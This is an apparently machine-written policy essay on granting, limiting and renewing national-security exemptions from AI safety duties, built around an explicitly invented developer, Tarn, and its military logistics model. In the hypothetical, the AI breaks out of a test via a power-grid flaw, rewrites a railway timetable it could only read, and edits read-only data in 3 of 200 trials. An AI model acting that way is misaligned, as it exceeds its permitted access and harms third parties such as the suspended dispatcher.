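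An official's main advantage at renewal is that the developer now has records from the first term, whereas the first decision depended on forecasts. If the developer never used the exemption, it probably doesn't need another one. But an army may want permission to skip a test only if a war starts. In that case, the government could let the exemption end and keep a short application ready for an emergency.

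A more senior approver won't necessarily be stricter. A cabinet secretary signed every Campbell order, and presidents themselves renewed the emergency over Iran. Senior officials are also busier and may sign whatever their staff prepare. Giving the decision to a more senior official is still worthwhile because it makes a more visible person responsible, but a later renewal should need approval from someone outside the executive.

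If the legislature decides on renewal, an unrelated dispute could block a renewal that soldiers need. The law could allow a single extension of up to 60 days if the independent reviewer recommends renewal and the legislature hasn't voted. After that the exemption should end unless the legislature has voted to renew it. If the law allowed repeated extensions, nobody would have much reason to hold the vote.

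Developers could get around the maximum by applying for a new exemption each time they release a new version. The official should therefore count the total time a developer has been exempt from the same duty for the same use, across all versions. If the need lasts longer than the maximum, the rule may be wrong for every developer in that position, and the legislature should consider changing it openly. The two-year exemptions for American coal plants in effect became permanent when the EPA weakened the underlying rule, so a maximum works only if the rule is still in force when the exemption ends.

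A developer might object that a temporary exemption makes military work too uncertain. It has to hire staff and buy computers years ahead, and it may decline a contract if it could lose its exemption halfway through. The government can reduce that uncertainty by publishing the tests for renewal in advance and deciding at least 30 days before the end date. If the contract is short, the government can also set the exemption's first term to match it. It shouldn't promise renewal, because then the developer would have no reason to prepare to comply.

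A developer should start planning its return to compliance when its first exemption term begins. Otherwise, it could dismiss the staff who write its incident reports, then argue two years later that it can't start reporting again. This resembles the argument that the Campbell plant must stay open because it would be hard to restart. A developer exempt from reporting should keep a secure record of each incident in the form the regulator normally requires. When the exemption ends, it can send new reports by the usual deadline and hand over the stored records as soon as they are safe to release.

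## A request worked through from receipt to expiry

This case is invented, including the country, the company and all the figures. A developer called Tarn sells an AI model to the public. It has also built a modified version for the army, which runs it on a classified network to plan supply convoys.

The country's AI law requires Tarn to publish a safety plan before it releases any version, report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days, and let employees report dangers without punishment. The regulator publishes the incident reports. The regulator can change any of these duties for up to two years if national security requires it and no milder measure would work. On the same terms, it can protect a supplier from lawsuits over military work, as long as the state compensates anyone the work injures.

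Existing laws are similar. California's SB 53 contains all three duties, though it keeps incident reports confidential, and New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, as IAPP's *The new frontier* notes.

### Day 0: receipt

In its letter, Tarn asks for release from all three duties and immunity from lawsuits, for both versions, for five years. The only reason it gives is that an enemy could learn how the army moves its supplies. A general has added a friendly covering note.

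The regulator replies the same day, telling Tarn that every duty applies until it decides on the request. It tells Tarn not to email anything classified and names a cleared official who can receive classified material in person. It also asks whether Tarn knows of any incident it has not reported, since a company might want an exemption mainly to avoid a report that is already due. Tarn says there is none, and the regulator keeps that answer on file.

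### Day 5: splitting the request

Tarn seeks immunity and exemption from three duties for each of two versions, which makes eight requests. The regulator rejects the four about the public version because Tarn's only evidence is about the army's network.

Tarn objects that the two versions share most of their weights, so a plan that described the public version's weaknesses would help an enemy attack the army's. The worry is reasonable, but an enemy can already buy the public version and look for its weaknesses. The public version's plan does not describe the army's data or the changes Tarn made for the army, which an enemy can't buy.

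Tarn also points to its contract, which forbids it to tell anyone outside the defence ministry about the system. The invented law makes no exception for contracts, but SB 53 does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) says that the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. The clause spares the developer from having to break either the contract or the law. But the developer and the federal body write the contract, so they could create the conflict themselves. A California official who hears this argument should ask for the exact contract term and the date the parties agreed to it.

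Four requests remain, all about the army's version. The regulator sends them to the ministry and asks what harm complying with each duty would cause, not whether the ministry supports the exemption.

### Day 15: the ministry states the harm

A deputy minister signs a two-page reply. Publishing the whole safety plan would reveal that the model relies heavily on one type of road sensor. In a test, army engineers had fed the model false readings from those sensors, and it sent 7 of 20 simulated convoys down a blocked road. An enemy who knew about the weakness could try the same thing.

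The ministry adds that a published incident report could show where a convoy had been and when. It worries that a whistleblower might describe the network to an official who lacks clearance. On immunity, it says Tarn sometimes has to update the model overnight and hesitates to do so without legal protection.

This covers the first three of the test's five questions: the harm, the duty that would cause it and the evidence. But the ministry does not explain why Tarn needs five years or why Tarn should be free to dismiss an engineer who reports a danger.

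### Day 25: a reviewer tests the alternatives

A cleared reviewer from the regulator spends a week at Tarn's office. She blacks out four passages of the safety plan, about three of its 40 pages, and gives the rest to two army analysts who have never seen the original. One of them identifies the sensors from a footnote about maintenance. The reviewer removes the footnote and tries again with two different analysts, who can't find the weakness.

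For the incident reports, she writes up an imaginary accident under the headings SB 53 requires: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. She finds that a short version without the date or place would be safe to show to people outside the army. The regulator needs the full version to investigate, so she sends it over the ministry's secure link, and a cleared colleague reads it three hours later.

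She then calls the secure telephone line that Tarn's employees can use to reach the ministry's inspector general. Nobody answers for two days. The ministry finds someone to staff the line before the regulator decides. Without her call, employees trying to use their right to report would have found the line unstaffed.

Finally, she reads the 11 written instructions that the ministry sent Tarn over the past year. Nine describe a particular task, so the ministry can evidently write precise instructions, but in the other two it tells the company only to "continue support".

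### Day 30: the decision

| What Tarn wanted | Decision for the army's version | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release from publishing a safety plan | Tarn may withhold five passages. It must publish the rest, explain the gaps and keep the full text | The second pair of analysts could not find the weakness |
| Release from reporting incidents | Tarn must still report within 15 days, over the secure link, and must warn anyone whose systems the model entered | The link protects the details, and the regulator still learns what happened |
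| Release from protecting whistleblowers | Refused | Employees can take secrets to the inspector general |
| Immunity from all lawsuits | Immunity only for acts that a named ministry official directed in writing beforehand | The ministry is responsible for those choices, and Tarn for the rest |
| A term of five years | One year | The army expects to replace the sensors in about a year |

The secure link and the warnings are substitute safeguards, so they start on the same day as the exemption. The regulator refuses the whistleblower request outright because a milder measure already meets the ministry's concern. SB 53 similarly protects employees who report to a federal authority or the state's attorney general.

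Like the American accounting exemption, the immunity depends on a specific written instruction. If the ministry sends Tarn another instruction to "continue support", Tarn should ask for a more specific one before relying on the immunity.

### The public notice

The regulator publishes this notice within a week:

> The AI Regulator has granted a national security exemption under section 12 of the AI Act. The exemption covers one system that the army uses. The developer may withhold parts of the system's safety plan and must report incidents to a cleared official. The developer has immunity only for acts that the defence ministry directed in writing. All other duties still apply. Director Ana Reyes signed the exemption, which ends on 31 May 2028. This year the regulator has granted two exemptions, refused three and renewed none.

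The ministry wanted to leave out the word "army". The regulator keeps it because generals have already talked publicly about using AI for logistics, but agrees not to name Tarn or mention convoys.

The hypothetical notice, like the ones for the air base at Groom Lake, leaves all other duties in force. President Bush signed one of the Groom Lake notices, *Presidential Determination No. 2003–39* (2003), on 16 September, but the Federal Register did not publish it until 21 October. Five weeks is about a tenth of a one-year exemption, so a law should set a deadline for publication.

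### If a power grid has an unpatched flaw

Suppose that Tarn's public version breaks out of a test through a flaw in software that controls power stations, and the software's maker needs three weeks to fix it. The regulator had refused Tarn any relief for the public version, but the unfixed flaw now justifies some. Tarn still has to report the incident, and it warns the grid operators immediately, but the regulator waits up to 30 days before publishing the report.

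The US Department of Justice (2023) would probably accept this reason. Its guidelines on delaying public notice of cyberattacks, under the rule that AT&T used, give the example of a software flaw with no available patch, where disclosure could lead to more attacks. They also let the department delay only part of the information, so the hypothetical regulator could announce the incident at once and leave out how it happened.

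Under the guidelines, the department can end a delay early if the danger passes. A company that wants more time should apply at least five business days before the delay runs out and estimate how long the danger will last. In Tarn's case, the fix might arrive on day 21 of the delay, but some operators can install it only when they shut down equipment for maintenance. Tarn would then have to apply by about day 23 and say how many power stations were still exposed. If every station had installed the fix by then, the regulator would publish the report without waiting for day 30.

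### If the army needs an answer in 48 hours

Suppose instead that the country is at war and the army needs a new version of the model within two days. Tarn has to publish a safety plan before releasing it, and the plan takes three weeks to write. Only this duty delays the delivery, so the emergency doesn't affect its other two duties.

A cleared official takes the ministry's call and asks which operation needs the new version and what would happen if the army kept using the old one. If the answers are plausible, the official allows delivery within the 48 hours and gives Tarn 30 days to finish the plan. The ministry confirms its answers in writing. During those 30 days the regulator follows the ordinary steps, including the reviewer's visit, and decides whether the relief should continue.

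Article 46 of the EU AI Act contains a similar procedure for police and civil protection authorities. In an emergency, they can start using a high-risk AI system before they have approval, provided they request approval without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard everything it produced.

Discarding the results makes sense for a list of suspects but not for a convoy that has already arrived, so the hypothetical regulator needs another way to deal with a false emergency. It could end the relief, then send the ministry's written answers to the legislature's defence committee, which can question the official who gave them.

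### If the ministry's only evidence comes from Tarn

Suppose the army never tested the sensors. Its statement repeats several sentences from Tarn's letter. When the regulator asks about them, the deputy minister says Tarn's engineers supplied the figures, so the regulator now has one source instead of two.

Tarn could still be right, because its engineers know the model better than anyone in the army does. The regulator therefore gives the ministry 30 days to do its own repeat of the test. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the FBI similarly adds findings from its own records to the company's account and consults other agencies before it refers a request.

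In the meantime, the regulator lets Tarn withhold the passages for 30 days. Withholding them needlessly would delay the public's access by a month, but publishing them couldn't be undone if the weakness turned out to be real. The regulator does not grant any immunity, because an injured person might then lose a claim because of evidence that nobody had checked. If the army's engineers can't mislead the model with false readings, Tarn has to publish the passages.

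### The incident in month eight

In the original case, the army's version also reads the national railway's timetable, so that convoys can meet freight trains. On 11 January 2028 it finds a way to change the timetable and moves four trains to free a line for the army. Nobody is hurt. The railway assumes that one of its dispatchers made a mistake and suspends him.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
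| 13 January | Tarn discovers the change |
| 16 January | Tarn has a fix ready |
| 20 January | Tarn reports the incident over the secure link and says that nobody could have foreseen it |
| 24 January | An engineer gives the inspector general a message from November in which she warned her manager about the railway link |
| 1 February | The ministry approves the fix |
| 2 February | The railway receives its warning and reinstates the dispatcher |

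Tarn met the 15-day deadline, but the railway waited 20 days because the ministry took that long to agree on one paragraph. Tarn then had to wait 16 days to fix the model because its contract forbids changes without the ministry's permission. A company in the United States could have the same problem under NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security. Such a rule is meant to keep military models predictable, but Tarn's model was already behaving in a way nobody had planned for, and the ministry could at least have disconnected it from the railway.

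The regulator also asks Tarn to test the public version. In 3 of 200 trials, it changes data it only had permission to read. Tarn has to add this result to the public version's safety plan, without mentioning the railway.

### The renewal decision

Tarn applies on 1 March to renew its exemption for another year on the same terms. Renewal requires fresh evidence and more senior approval, so the prime minister decides, with advice from the regulator.

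The regulator recommends keeping the parts of the exemption that protect the army and removing the part that mainly protects Tarn. Tarn gave the regulator a false account of what its staff had known, which could justify ending the whole exemption, but the withheld passages also protect the soldiers in the convoys, who did nothing wrong. When the army repeats its test in March, it can still mislead the model, and the new sensors are late.

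On 28 April the prime minister makes these decisions:

- **Safety plan:** Tarn may withhold the five passages for another six months. It must add a public sentence saying that the system once changed data on a civilian network without permission.
- **Incident reports:** Tarn keeps using the secure link for the same six months. The ministry must agree on the wording of warnings in advance, so that the next victim gets one within two days.
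- **Safety fixes:** The ministry must approve or reject a fix within 24 hours, or disconnect the model from the system at risk.
- **Immunity:** It ends on 31 May. Acts that the ministry directed in writing before then stay protected, but no instruction told the model to change the timetable, so the railway can sue Tarn.

The ministry warns that Tarn may now refuse some overnight updates. The prime minister accepts this risk because Tarn had a warning about the railway link and did not pass it on. The regulator opens a separate case over the false report.

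The prime minister also publishes the reasons, whereas the American notices for Groom Lake gave none. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995) and the 2003 notice both open with the finding that exempting the base is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Readers of the 2003 notice can't tell whether officials had reconsidered the question or copied the earlier notice.

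The army installs the new sensors in September 2028. The withheld passages describe a weakness that no longer exists, so Tarn does not apply for a third term. It publishes the full plan when the exemption expires on 30 November, and from then on the regulator publishes its incident reports too.
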